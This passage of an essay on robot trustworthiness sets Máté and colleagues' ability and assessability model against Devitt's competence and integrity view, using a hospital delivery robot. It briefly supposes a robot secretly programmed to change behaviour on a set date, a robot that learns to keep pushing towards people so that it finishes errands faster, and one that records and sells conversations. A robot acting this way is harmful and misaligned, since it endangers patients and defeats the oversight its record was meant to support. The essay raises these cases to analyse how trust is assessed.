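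Máté and colleagues found broad agreement on the two pillars. Of the 20 works they compare in a table, 17 include something that fits each pillar. They chose the works and interpreted their terms, so they don't present the table as proof of a consensus.

Ability consists of validity (doing what the requirements call for), reliability, safety, security and resilience. Engineers already measure most of these, using metrics such as mean time to failure, integrity levels and recovery time. Assessability consists of transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. Its measures are less standardised, and include how well users understand explanations, how accurately they predict the system's behaviour and how complete its logs are. Prediction accuracy seems the most useful of these for calibrating trust. A hospital could ask its nurses each evening how many errands the robot will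 complete overnight, then compare their answers with the log in the morning.

Máté and colleagues apply the model to a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owners and certifiers want different things.

| | Owners | Certification agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Cleans the whole floor, gets itself unstuck, returns to its dock, doesn't leak camera images | Documented mean time to failure, electrical safety, security analysis, compliance with data protection law |
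| Assessability | Clear status lights and simple reasons for what it does | Standardised logs, cleaning history, a record of who accessed the data |

They leave safety, security and accountability out of the owners' list because owners mostly don't think about them, but add privacy for models with cameras. They then set levels for each attribute separately. For example, a vacuum might need to cover more than 80 percent of the floor for level 1 and more than 98 percent for level 4. Separate levels prevent high scores on some attributes from hiding a serious weakness in another. But basing the list on what people care about is risky, because a battery that might catch fire makes a vacuum less trustworthy even if its owner hasn't thought about fires.

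Nobody has yet tested the model empirically. Máté and colleagues plan case studies in more critical fields, and they want stakeholders to check that the scores correlate with their perceived trust. This would be a good test only if people's trust already matched how dependable robots are. Volunteers followed a robot that had just got lost, so an accurate score for that robot would not have matched their trust. A better test would be whether people who see the scores make better decisions about when to rely on a robot.

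Some ways of making a robot easier to assess may only make people trust it more. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people in a simulated emergency saw a robot point one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. They were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. But a robot that has lost track of its position can say "This exit is closer" just as convincingly. An explanation helps people calibrate their trust only if it also makes them less likely to follow a robot that is wrong.

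People may also trust a very capable machine less because they can't judge what it is doing. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, proposes that trust rises with competence until the machine is about as good as a human, and falls once its competence goes far beyond what people can understand. The example is a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move was strong, but Lee could not make sense of it at the time. Devitt says the proposal needs testing. If it is right, making a robot more dependable could eventually make people trust it less.

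Few nurses could assess a modern robot in detail. Devitt suggests that people base their trust in complex systems on their trust in groups that have earned it, such as regulators, manufacturers and operating teams. A nurse can trust an engineer who has reviewed the robot's safety case, but her trust in the robot will then be only as well calibrated as her trust in the engineer.

### Whether dependability is enough

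Suppose the manufacturer built the delivery robot to record conversations in the corridors and sell them to advertisers. The robot never loses a parcel or a recording, so it dependably does what its makers intended, but few patients would call it trustworthy.

Máté and colleagues accept that their two pillars do not determine whether the intended behaviour is desirable. They treat privacy, fairness and other ethical concerns as limits on what a system's makers should intend. If the requirements include "do not record conversations", obeying that rule is part of the robot's validity, and so of its ability.

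The standard account of dependability partly covers this, because meeting a faulty specification doesn't count as correct service. A hospital that had never agreed to the recordings could therefore count them as a failure. But if the hospital ordered them, the robot is delivering correct service to the hospital while acting against the patients' interests, and the standard account gives no way to decide whose needs should count.

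Devitt uses a model of trust from business management that adds integrity to competence. Competence covers skills, reliability and experience, while integrity covers motives, honesty and character. Between people, a single lapse of integrity can destroy trust in a way that a single incompetent act doesn't. Devitt thinks one error can be enough to destroy trust in a machine, and mentions an image classifier that mistook wavy lines for a starfish. Violette and colleagues' participants were more forgiving, although they had only two dollars at stake on each bet.

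Máté and colleagues reply that such notions come from trust between people and don't carry over directly to machines, because a system can't intend good or be honest the way a human can. They find integrity hard to quantify and suggest covering it under validity and transparency. People would likewise use transparency to check a manufacturer's good intentions.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Devitt also suggests that integrity may matter in the people and companies behind a machine rather than in the machine itself, and that users could base their trust on "reliable operations built by high-integrity organisations". Lee and See similarly base trust partly on the designers' purpose, along with the machine's performance and how it works. On any of these accounts, someone has to consider what the robot's makers intended.

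Even a hospital that cares only about dependability has a reason to ask whether the robot's manufacturer is honest. If the manufacturer deletes embarrassing entries from the failure log, every failure rate the hospital calculates from it will be too low. Transparency therefore helps only if outsiders can check the log against something else, such as the wards' own records of missing parcels.

Devitt also describes a robot that passes every test and works well for years, but whose programmers have secretly set it to change its behaviour on a certain date. Its record before that date could not reveal the instruction. The delivery robot's short wheel counter is an accidental version of the same problem. An engineer who reads the program can find a short counter and might find a hidden date, and this is a strong argument for assessability. Reading the program helps much less when the controller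 is a neural network whose behaviour nobody can work out from its numbers.

Past service is an even weaker guide when a robot keeps learning after deployment. Máté and colleagues note that the equivalence between trustworthiness and dependability weakens for learning systems, and call for continued verification as such systems adapt. If the delivery robot adjusted its driving after every shift, it might learn that people step aside when it keeps moving towards them. It would then complete its errands faster, with no failures, until it met a patient who couldn't step aside. The 152 failure-free hours that would justify a night alone take 19 nights to collect, so they would come from 19 slightly different versions of the robot, all different from the one working tonight.

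This is a problem for dependability as a measured failure rate more than for dependability as a definition. A robot that will start bumping into patients next month doesn't have the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, however good its record is, but the hospital can't learn this from the record. The hospital could switch off the robot's learning before the test begins and treat each later batch of learned changes as a software update, with its own supervised period. The robot would then adapt more slowly to a new ward or a rearranged corridor, and might need more help there in the meantime.
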